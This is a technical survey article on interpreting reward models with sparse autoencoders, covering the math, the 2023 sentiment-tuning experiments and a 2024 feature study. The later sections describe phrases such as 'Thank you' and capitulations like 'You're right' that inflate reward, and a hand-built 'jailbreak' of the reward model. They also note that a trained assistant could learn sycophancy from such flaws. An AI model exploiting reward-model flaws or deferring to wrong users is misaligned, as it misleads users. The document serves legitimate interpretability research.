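# Sparse autoencoder features inside language-model reward models

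## Reward models, value heads and sparse autoencoders

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to output a single number for a prompt and a response, with higher numbers for responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The chatbot can therefore pick up whatever the reward model has learned to favour, including things nobody wanted. The reward model outputs no explanation with the score, and it usually has billions of parameters.

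A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much smaller network used to study the inside of a larger one. It rewrites a vector of the larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as apologies or web links. Since 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on the activations of reward models to find which features raise the score, which lower it, and by how much.

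### From language model to reward model

A transformer language model splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts that vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove the unembedding and put a single linear layer, the value head, in its place. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes this recipe, with the score taken at the last token. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the last token is the one position whose vector can draw on the whole prompt and the whole response. If h is that vector after the final layer, the score is

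r = w·h + b

where w is a list of learned weights as long as h, b is one learned constant, and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model, h has 4,096 entries, and the head collapses them into one number.

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels say which response won and nothing about the margin, so the training needs a rule that links scores to wins. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss from there. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, p_i = e^(r_i), then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i):

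P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training maximises the probability of the observed labels, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen response a 50 percent chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, its probability rises to 88 percent and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The standard set-up updates the layers below the head as well as the head itself, so fine-tuning can change both what h contains and how the head converts it to a score. Developers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

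The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every probability unchanged. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the model could also add 5 to the scores of all answers about cooking and subtract 3 from the scores of all answers about code without changing the loss. A score of 1.3 therefore means little on its own. Training shapes the reward gap, which is the score of one response minus the score of another response to the same prompt.

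Raw reward levels do carry some information about quality, however, even though the pairwise loss does not train for it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored a pool of responses to many prompts and kept the top 30 percent. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt, which preserves the rankings within each prompt. The human-rated helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six reward models tested. For the three trained on pairwise preferences, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Still, a feature that adds the same amount to both responses in a pair has no influence on which one wins.

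### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious place to look for reasons is the individual entries of h or the individual neurons of a layer. This tends to fail, because one neuron often fires on several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores far more concepts than its vectors have entries, each as a direction of its own, and gets away with it because only a few concepts are active at a time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the decomposition that an SAE learns on this basis:

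x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M + b_dec

The vector x is an activation from some layer. Each d_i is a decoder direction of length one, each f_i (zero or positive) is the strength with which feature i fires on this input, and b_dec is a constant vector. The encoder computes the strengths by multiplying x by a learned matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. The decoder adds up the directions, each weighted by its strength. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it has many more directions than x has dimensions. In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, the dictionary for the reward models had 16,384 features, with 64 allowed to fire at a time.

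The SAE trains on reconstruction alone, with no labels for what its features should mean. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it fires, or they have a language model read them, which is called automated interpretation.

Minimising reconstruction error alone does not limit how many features an SAE uses, so an SAE also needs a mechanism that keeps the feature strengths sparse. SAE variants differ mainly in this mechanism.

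The original method adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to the sum of all feature strengths times a coefficient λ. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a count has no useful gradient. The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. If a single feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + f, where f is the strength it assigns to the feature. The minimum is at f = ½, so the penalty halves the feature even though a perfect reconstruction was available. In a reward model, this would also reduce the feature's apparent share of the score, and the missing part would be counted as error.

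Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed gated SAEs, which split the encoder into two paths. The first determines whether a feature is active, and the second estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, and an auxiliary loss term keeps that path useful for reconstruction. In their tests on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, this design removed the shrinkage, and gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity.

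TopK SAEs drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought the method to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They also reduced the number of dead features, which stop firing during training and never fire again. Up to 90 percent of a dictionary's features died without countermeasures, but with them only 7 percent died in the largest SAE, which had 16 million features. Work on reward models has used both newer designs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports using gated SAEs, and Shi and colleagues chose TopK.

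Papers usually describe the result with two numbers, L0 (the average number of active features per token) and the share of variance explained. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates the share explained by summing the variance of the reconstruction error over all entries of the vector, dividing by the summed variance of the vector itself, and subtracting the quotient from 1. Many papers instead report the share left unexplained.

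Reconstruction accuracy means little without the number of active features, and vice versa. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used test suite, includes principal component analysis as a baseline. It reconstructs every vector perfectly but uses nearly all of its components each time, so it doesn't simplify anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could also reconstruct perfectly, with only one active feature per token, by storing a separate direction for every possible vector.

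For ordinary language models, researchers also test an SAE by replacing the real activation with its reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much worse it predicts text. On the usual "loss recovered" score, 100 percent means the predictions are no worse, and 0 means they are as bad as when the activation is replaced with zeros. This score makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-feature SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A reward model outputs a score instead of next-token predictions, so the equivalent test is how much the reconstruction changes the reward score.

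None of this establishes that the features are the ones the model uses, since nobody has a list of those. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the more ambitious quality measures in the SAEBench suite and found that scores on two of them could get worse the longer an SAE trained. None of the six distinguished between SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error did. Reconstruction error is therefore the most consistent measure available, though it measures how closely an SAE reproduces the vector and not what the features mean.

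### The score as a sum of features

A reward model offers something that a chatbot does not. Its output is a single linear reading of one vector, so an SAE trained on that vector splits the score itself into parts. Write the reconstruction error as e, so that the decomposition becomes exact:

h = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec + e

Substitute this into r = w·h + b and multiply out:

r = Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec + b + w·e

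The feature's reward alignment, w·d_i, is how much the score rises for each unit of that feature. It depends only on the weights of the SAE and the head, so one can compute it for the whole dictionary without running the model on any text. Multiplying it by f_i, the feature's strength on a given response, gives the feature's contribution to that response's score. The two middle terms are the same for every response, so they cancel when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary does not capture.

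Nadaf (2026) writes the same decomposition with an "approximately equal" sign and no error term in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models. Including the error term is safer, because the share of variance explained does not usefully bound the error's effect on the score. Only the part of e that points along w reaches the score, so an SAE that misses 10 percent of the variance may lose none of the information the head uses, or most of it.

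The derivation also skips over the normalisation layer that most models have between the last layer and the head. This layer divides the vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Nadaf treats the layer as absorbed into w. That is exact for the gains, which are fixed and can be multiplied into the weights, but not for the division, because the divisor changes from response to response. The identity holds strictly if the SAE trains on the vector after normalisation, or if one computes each response's divisor and holds it fixed while splitting up that response's score.

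In an invented example, two responses answer the same prompt. Both are on topic, but only response A opens with an apology and includes a URL. In A, the apology feature fires at 3.0 and has a reward alignment of +0.2, so it contributes +0.6. The URL feature fires at 2.0 with an alignment of −0.4, so it contributes −0.8.

| Term | Response A | Response B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic feature | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
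| Apology feature | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| URL feature | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Constant (w·b_dec + b) | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Error (w·e) | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Score | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.4 |

The on-topic feature contributes the most to both scores but nothing to the gap. The apology and URL features nearly offset each other, leaving B ahead by 0.2. The other 0.2, half of the gap, comes from the error term, which the dictionary does not explain. Yet the error is only about a tenth of either score, so an SAE with errors of that size would look accurate if judged by how well it reproduces individual scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.4 gives B a 60 percent chance of being preferred, while the named features alone would give it 55 percent. If the signs of the two errors were swapped, the responses would tie at 1.1.

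### Features in earlier layers

The identity holds only for the vector that the head takes as input, and many dictionaries are trained on earlier layers. Shi and colleagues trained theirs three-quarters of the way up the model, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses layer 12, in the middle. A feature at these layers still contributes f_i (w·d_i) directly to the reward, because later layers only add to the residual stream and its direction therefore carries through to the head. But the feature also changes what every later layer writes to the stream. A feature for insults might have a reward alignment of exactly zero and still lower the reward substantially, if it causes a later layer to write a direction with a negative reward alignment. A later layer can also cancel the effect of a feature whose alignment looks strong.

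The head reads only the last token, so a mid-layer feature that fires on a URL in the second sentence affects the score only if attention in a later layer carries its information to that token.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid these problems by changing the model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, they remove every layer above the SAE and feed the feature strengths directly to the value head, so the score is by construction a weighted sum of feature strengths with no error term. In an unmodified reward model, researchers have to measure or estimate a feature's effect on the score.

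Ablation measures a feature's effect on the score by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation, leaving everything else in place, including the reconstruction error, and running the remaining layers to see how far the score moves. This takes one extra run per feature per text, which is a lot of compute with thousands of features. Attribution patching takes less. It uses a single backward pass to get the slope of the score with respect to every feature, then multiplies each slope by the feature's strength to estimate the effect of ablating it. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as the feature's strength falls to zero, so it is inaccurate where attention or normalisation makes the change nonlinear. At the last layer, with the normalisation divisor held fixed, the score is linear in the feature's strength with slope w·d_i, so ablation, the gradient estimate and the identity all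 give the same number.

### Preference, contribution and effect

Studies of reward models make three different kinds of statement about a feature, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

A feature is associated with human preference if it fires more on chosen responses than on rejected ones. The contrastive score that Shi and colleagues used to find safety features measures this association. The calculation doesn't use the value head, so a feature can score highly and have no effect on the reward, or even lower it. If the annotators had preferred response A in the example, the URL feature would have fired only on the chosen response and looked like something people want, while lowering that response's reward by 0.8.

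A feature can contribute to the score in the sense that f_i (w·d_i) is nonzero. This is a precise fact about the model, but it describes only what is in the final vector, not what the score would have been without some earlier part of the computation.

Changing a feature can also change the score, which only an intervention can show. Below the last layer, this effect can be larger or smaller than the feature's contribution, since other pathways may compensate for whatever the researcher removes. Nadaf compared the two quantities for the attention and MLP sublayers of two widely used reward models and found that contribution did not predict effect. Even a clean ablation measures the effect of changing activations rather than text. Setting the apology feature to zero leaves every other feature at that layer unchanged, whereas deleting the apology from the response would change many of them.

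## 2023: First dictionaries, trained on models tuned for sentiment

The first dictionaries in this line of work were trained on language models tuned with a reward, rather than on reward models themselves. In an experiment posted in 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune Pythia models, a family of small, openly available language models, to write positive film reviews. The models had 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the tuned models and looked for traces of the reward among the features.

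The model being trained, called the policy, outputs next-token probabilities, so it has no value head and its features have no reward alignment. The experiment could therefore show what a model learns from a reward, but not how a reward model computes a score.

### A reward with an answer key

Each policy read the opening of a review from the film site IMDb and continued it. For most runs, the reward came from VADER, a lexicon in which human annotators rated words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings averaged for each word. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Training Objectives*, give the formula:

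reward = (1/5) × Σ V(word), limited to the range from −10 to +10

V(word) is the word's average rating, and words outside the lexicon count as 0. "Great" is rated 3.1 and "bad" −2.5, so a text with one of each and no other rated words gets a reward of 0.12. Without the limits, large rewards made the training collapse. The training also penalised the policy when its predictions moved far from those of the base model, the version before tuning.

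In one run with Pythia-70m, the reward was instead the raw score that a sentiment classifier gave to the label "positive". The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model trained on film reviews. It is the closest thing to a reward model in the study, but the dictionaries were trained on the policy's activations.

A word list is a crude stand-in for human preferences. But unlike a reward model trained on preference pairs, it gives researchers the true reward of every word, so they can check what the policy learned against it.

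### Features that two dictionaries share

The dictionary an SAE learns depends on its size, its settings and its random starting point, so a single feature may be an accident of one training run. Marks and colleagues therefore trained two dictionaries for each layer and kept the features that appeared in both:

1. They measured how far each layer's weights had moved during tuning, as a Euclidean distance, and chose the five layers that had moved most. These were mostly later layers. Pythia-70m has only six layers, so there the step excluded just one.
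2. On each chosen layer, they trained two SAEs of different size with an L1 penalty. The SAEs read the activations of the layer's MLP, the sublayer that processes each token separately, while the model ran on IMDb reviews. For Pythia-70m, the two dictionaries had 512 and 1,024 features.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the two dictionaries and kept the ten features per layer with the closest match.
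4. They had GPT-4 describe those features.

They repeated the procedure on the base model for comparison.

The measure in step 3 is maximum cosine similarity. For a feature with direction d in dictionary D, it is the highest cosine between d and any direction d′ in the other dictionary D′:

MCS(d) = max over d′ in D′ of cos(d, d′)

A value of 1 means that the other dictionary contains the same direction. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 1,024 other random ones would typically be around 0.15, so a value near 1 is very unlikely to occur by chance. Averaging over all the features in D gives the mean maximum cosine similarity, which measures how well the two dictionaries match. Earlier work by Lee Sharkey and colleagues had supported the method in toy models, where they knew the true features and could confirm that the shared ones were among them.

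Matching features across the two dictionaries guards against artefacts of dictionary size and initialisation, but not of the data, because both SAEs learned from the same film reviews. The matching also ranks features without requiring a minimum similarity, so the top ten in a layer qualify even if the two dictionaries agree poorly. Both dictionaries were also very small, and the smaller one had no more directions than the activation vector had entries, which leaves little room to separate concepts in superposition.

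GPT-4 was given the five reviews that activated a feature most strongly, each cut to its first 50 tokens, along with the feature's activation at each token, and wrote a description of the feature. It then predicted the activations from that description, which was graded by the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

### Film-opinion features

In the Pythia-70m model tuned on the classifier's reward, 21 of the 50 feature descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the base model. In the tuned model, these were concentrated in layer 4, where they made up eight of the ten descriptions. Many of the remaining features responded to names, film titles, broken-up words or the beginnings of sentences.

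The increase is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. If the features were independent draws, a difference of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The two counts may also use slightly different criteria, since Marks and colleagues describe the 21 as mentioning "opinions or reviews" and the 13 as "focused on sentiment" in film reviews.

Marks and colleagues doubted GPT-4's descriptions of the features. They argued that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to devote 13 of 50 features to opinions about films, so the inputs had probably skewed what GPT-4 wrote. If a feature fires on any negative opinion but every sample text is a film review, GPT-4 cannot distinguish it from a feature that fires only on negative film reviews. The SAEs were also trained on film reviews, so the dictionaries were likely to favour whatever varies among them. Marks and colleagues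 concluded that they could not show that the model had properly internalised the reward.

For the models tuned on the VADER lexicon, they looked up the words of GPT-4's feature descriptions in the lexicon and added up the absolute values of the scores. They reasoned that a model with a better grasp of the lexicon should have more features with emotionally loaded descriptions.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Increase |
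|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 58.1 | 90.9 | 56% |
| Pythia-160m | 43.4 | 68.1 | 57% |
| Pythia-410m | 58.5 | 80.6 | 38% |

The total rose in all three models, a more consistent result than the single comparison of film features. But the total depends on GPT-4's choice of words, and taking absolute values discards the sign. Features for praise and insults therefore raise the total equally, although the policy is rewarded for praise and penalized for insults. Marks and colleagues called the metric "fairly primitive" and noted that it ignores how strongly each feature fires.

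### Estimating the feedback with probes

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, the follow-up presented at NeurIPS in 2024, compares the policy with the true reward more directly. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear models that take a network's activations as input, to predict the feedback that a piece of text would have received during tuning. They use "learned feedback pattern" for what they had first called an "implicit reward model", and both terms refer to what the policy absorbs during tuning, not to a separate network.

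They tuned three small open models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, on the VADER reward. They also added two tasks closer to ordinary practice, with Google's Gemma-2b-it as a fourth model. One task used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where the chosen responses are the more helpful and harmless ones, and the other used a dataset where they are the more toxic ones. Both tasks used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model.

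The probes needed a target value for each text. To get one, the researchers built sets of three texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They passed the activations from the five most-changed layers through the smaller SAEs and joined the results into one long vector, A. The target for a text is its distance from the neutral version:

Δ₊ = ‖A(positive) − A(neutral)‖

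Δ₋ = −‖A(negative) − A(neutral)‖

The researchers trained the probe to predict Δ from A. For the lexicon task, they rescaled Δ to the range of the reward and compared the probe's prediction for each word with its VADER rating. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that the two lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

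| VADER task | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | GPT-Neo-125m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.042 | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| p-value | 0.26 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| Positive words given the right sign | 81.4% | 82.4% | 76.4% |
| Negative words given the right sign | 92.2% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

A probe with random weights scored −0.037. Only the result for Pythia-160m, a tau of 0.093, is statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect is small, since a tau of 0.093 means the probe ranks about 55 percent of word pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

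The low correlations are hard to reconcile with the high sign accuracy unless the full test was heavily weighted towards words of one sign. A probe that gets the sign right for about four words in five will rank most positive words above most negative ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative words, that alone would produce a tau of about 0.3, even if the probe could not distinguish "good" from "marvelous". For the thirty GPT-Neo-125m words that the paper lists with both values, tau is about 0.5, not 0.023. Marks and colleagues attribute the low correlations to unbalanced training data and the difficulty of recovering fine-grained word values, but that difficulty alone cannot explain the gap.

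On the two preference tasks, the probes only had to classify a text as positive or negative, and they were almost never wrong:

| Model | Helpful and harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 99.92% | 99.88% |
| Pythia-160m | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Gemma-2b | 99.97% | 99.88% |

These numbers are weak evidence of what tuning changed. A distance is never negative, so the sign of Δ comes from the researchers' labels, not the policy. For both tasks, they took texts from the HH-RLHF test set and made positive, neutral and negative rewrites based on a language model's ratings of toxicity, danger and bias. For the toxic task, they swapped the positive and negative labels. Swapping labels does not make the two groups harder to tell apart, so policies rewarded for harmlessness and for toxicity can both score near 100 percent. Base models also represent the difference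 between polite and abusive text. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training the same probe on the base model, but the reported baseline was the probe with random weights.

### Checking the features

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the probes and GPT-4 identified the same features. GPT-4 described the features shared by both dictionaries and marked those relevant to the tuning task. On inputs where the probe predicted strongly positive feedback, the marked features were active 14 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 9 percent for the average feature. This shows some agreement, though the same pattern would appear if the marked features fired often on all text.

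In a small test of the descriptions, two authors each answered 40 questions that asked them to pick GPT-4's description of a feature from among four, or choose none. They picked the right one 67.5 and 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four.

In the only causal test, the researchers ablated the features that GPT-4 had marked, let the policy write 1,000 continuations, and scored these with the lexicon. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, and it stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. So the marked features account for at most a modest part of the policy's reward. Even the 13 percent drop in Pythia-160m could reflect general damage, because the researchers did not compare it with the effect of ablating random features. Ablating features in a reward model would change how it scores a fixed text, whereas this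 test changed what the policy wrote and kept the scoring rule fixed.

A policy also gets feedback only on what it writes, so it learns from a narrower range of text than a reward model has to judge. Marks and colleagues found that the probe for Pythia-160m was more accurate on words that the tuned policy wrote more often. A rare insult may still affect the reward even if the policy has no feature for it, and a sentiment feature in a tuned policy may be left over from pretraining.

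A dictionary must fit both the base model and the tuned model to separate what tuning added from what was already there. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE per layer on pooled activations from a base model and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on maths problems, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. The features that grew most mainly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the delimiters around equations. Adding their directions to the activations of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5 to 19 percent, about the level the training had reached.

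## 2024: Which features move the score of a 7B preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in the forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a reward model itself, which they call a "preference model", to test how a feature changes the score of a fixed text. Brinkmann trained the SAEs. Riggs searched them for features that affected the score, wrote texts meant to exploit those features, and then ablated the features to see whether the effect went away.

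### The model, the dictionaries and the data

The reward model was openly available and had been trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Riggs named its base model as GPT-J, a language model from 2021, but qualified this with "I think" in one comment. The post lists the reward model at 6.9 billion parameters, while GPT-J has about 6 billion.

Brinkmann trained six gated SAEs on the residual stream, at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH-RLHF dialogues. Each had about 32,000 features for vectors of about 4,000 entries. None was trained on the vector that the value head reads, so Riggs could not calculate each feature's exact contribution to the score from the weights and had to estimate or measure it.

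The dictionaries for the later layers were poor, with features that were harder to interpret and more variance left unexplained for a given number of active features. At layer 20 the unexplained share was very high, yet the reconstructions had a high cosine similarity with the original vectors. This can happen if all activations at that layer share a large constant part. Suppose the shared part has length 10 and the part that varies between texts has length 1, at right angles to it. A reconstruction that returns only the shared part has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original but explains none of the variance. Reward gaps depend on what differs between texts, so the high unexplained variance is a concern despite the high cosine similarity. Riggs suspected, but did not test, that the late layers of a reward model may not be sparse sums of features.

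HH-RLHF has about 160,000 preference pairs. Riggs dropped the longest, scored the rest with the reward model, and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses. These pairs are a good place to look for features with large effects, but they are only 1.3 percent of the data. Riggs acknowledged that the search would miss many features that matter elsewhere. It could easily miss a feature that shifts thousands of scores by a small amount.

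### Attribution patching

Each dictionary had 32,000 features, so Riggs began with attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut. Nanda proposed it for ordinary language models in *Attribution Patching*, and Samuel Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied it to SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

Take one feature at one token, with strength f and decoder direction d. Keep everything else at that layer fixed, and let r(s) be the score the model would output if the feature had strength s. The actual score is r(f), the score after ablation is r(0), and the effect of ablation is

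Δ = r(0) − r(f)

Attribution patching replaces the curve r with its tangent at f:

r(0) ≈ r(f) − f · r′(f), so Δ ≈ −f · r′(f)

The slope r′(f) is easy to get. Raising the feature's strength by a small amount ε adds εd to the activation vector x, so the score changes by ε times the dot product of d with g, the gradient of the score with respect to x:

r′(f) = g · d

One backward pass computes g for every token, and multiplying g by the matrix of decoder directions gives the slope for every feature in the dictionary. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every possible ablation at that layer.

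The exact effect is −f times the average slope between 0 and f. Attribution patching uses the slope at f instead, so it is exact only if the slope is constant. Suppose a feature lowers the score by 1 point per unit up to a strength of 2, and has no effect beyond that. On a text where it fires at 4, ablating it would raise the score by 2 points. But the slope at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

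Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging slopes from several points along the way. In the example, the slopes at strengths 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 are −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.5, and −4 × −0.5 gives the correct answer of 2. Riggs used four steps, which took roughly four times as much compute as a single gradient. Even with more steps, the estimate may not be exact, because researchers usually save compute by weakening all the features of a layer together. The averaged slope then describes a joint change, while the later ablation removes one feature and leaves the others at full strength.

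Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading term of attribution patching's error for a single feature is ½ f² r″(f), where f is the feature's activation and r″ is the curvature of the score. If the curvature stays the same, doubling the activation quadruples this term. They trace most of the curvature to nonlinearities in later layers, not in the component under study. This fits Nanda's observation that the method works well for small changes, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

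Tests of the method on language models have had mixed results. Marks, Rager and colleagues found that the estimates for SAE features in Pythia-70m were mostly close to the true effects but too small in the earliest layers, where ten steps of integrated gradients helped considerably. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang found that ten steps cut the error on the most important heads from 18 to 3 percent in GPT-2, on a task where the model chooses between two names. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, the error fell only from 52 to 41 percent. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak match (R² = 0.27) between estimated and true effects for connections between components, with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model.

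Riggs and Brinkmann took the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, ablated each in turn, and recorded the actual change in the score. This took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate all 32,000 features. They did not report how well the estimates matched the true effects in their reward model.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied the same two-step procedure and found that it can miss important features. The second step catches features whose estimates were too high, but features whose estimates were too low never reach it. The saturated feature in the example above would be missed for this reason. A feature might also be missed if its direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, because a small error in either part can then remove most of the estimate. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the discarded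 components to bound how much the first step could have missed. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead uses a few exact results to correct the remaining estimates, and reports that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in GPT-2. Riggs and Brinkmann made neither check, so although the effects they measured are real, their list of important features may be incomplete.

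### Features that lower the score

Feature 11612 at layer 12 fires mainly on "know" after "I don't", with a strength of about 50, and more weakly on a few other words. In one preference pair, the response annotators preferred contained the phrase and scored 4.79. Ablating the feature raised that score by 1.23 points, to 6.02. The rejected response didn't activate the feature, so ablation could not change its score.

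Riggs then wrote test responses by hand. "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke. Ablating the feature raised the score of every response on which it fired, but didn't fully close the gap. Punctuation accounted for part of the remaining difference, since near-identical responses scored higher with it than without.

The second pattern was repetition. Of four acceptable answers, the one that repeated the assistant's earlier answer scored lowest, even though the user had asked the assistant to repeat it. All four scored higher than Riggs's four baseline answers. Ablating the repetition feature alone did not close the gap between the repeat and the other three. After Riggs changed the assistant's earlier answer to the best-scoring wording, ablation closed most of the gap.

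He suspected feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several features, and searched the dictionary for related ones. He found feature 18119, which fires on punctuation that follows repeated text. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with that of the first feature, about twice the similarity of around 0.065 expected for the closest match among 32,000 random directions in about 4,000 dimensions. When he ablated both features, three of the four acceptable answers scored about the same, but the fourth still scored lower.

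This was also one of the patterns that Riggs tested on more than a few examples. Averaged over five questions and four paraphrases of each answer, ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the unrelated baseline answers. So the features respond to repeated wording much more than to repeated meaning. But Riggs could not close the gap completely, even by also ablating the next few most important features.

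URLs lowered the score through several related features. One fired on the "://" after "https", another on the slash after ".com", and others on similar fragments. Their decoder directions were fairly close to one another. Riggs found that made-up URLs scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Ablating the strongest URL feature didn't equalize the scores, and neither did ablating the top five together.

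### Features that raise the score

Polite phrases were the clearest cases of undeserved reward. Adding "Thank you" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" raised it much more. Riggs identified four features responsible for this. They fire on "Thank you", on "No problem!" only if "Thank you" comes first, on the word "problem" in that phrase, and on the punctuation after "Thank you".

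He tested all four on two wordings of the answer, placing the phrases before or after it. Ablation lowered the inflated scores, in one case by a lot, but only two of the variants fell to the level of the plain answer. Ablation did not change the scores of three control texts.

A response could also gain a lot of reward by saying that the user was right and the assistant was wrong. When Riggs ablated two features for "You're right" and one for "I stand corrected", the score fell, but by much less than the gain. The pattern held when he replaced the question about Paris with questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. An assistant trained against this reward model could therefore learn to give in to users even when they were wrong.

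Riggs also combined several of the phrases into one high-scoring response, which he called a "jailbreak" of the reward model. All of his jailbreaks were shorter than 100 tokens, and none involved a multi-turn conversation. The post focuses on features that look like mistakes, but Riggs noted that many others seemed to track helpfulness, such as those for staying on topic and using correct grammar.

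### What remained after ablation

Riggs and Brinkmann tried for a couple of hours but did not fully explain any of the five patterns in terms of features, which they listed among their main findings. They showed scores before and after ablation for most of the tests, but did not calculate what share of reward gaps the features explained across the dataset.

The remaining gaps have several possible causes. If a concept is split over ten features and the researcher finds five, the other five still affect the score. The SAE's reconstruction error stays in place during ablation and may also carry part of the concept. An ablation at layer 12 leaves the earlier text intact, including any information about it that other tokens already hold. Some of the gap may be unrelated to the concept, because adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer also changes its length, punctuation and last token, which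 the value head reads from. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

The failure was clearer for several features that fired on the names of famous people or films. They appeared to matter for the reward on dataset texts, but Riggs could not use them to write prompts that changed the score as expected. He later guessed that they belonged to a group of features for items in a list, and that the names themselves didn't matter, but he didn't test this either. Feature descriptions can mislead, because a feature that fires on film titles may affect the score for a reason that has little to do with films.

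### Would reading the scored examples have been enough?

In the comments, one reader asked whether Riggs could have found the same things without an SAE, by reading high-scoring responses, noticing that many contain "thank you", adding the phrase to other responses and checking whether the scores rise. The reader said that people at AI companies already work this way and have found strong spurious preferences, such as one for longer answers.

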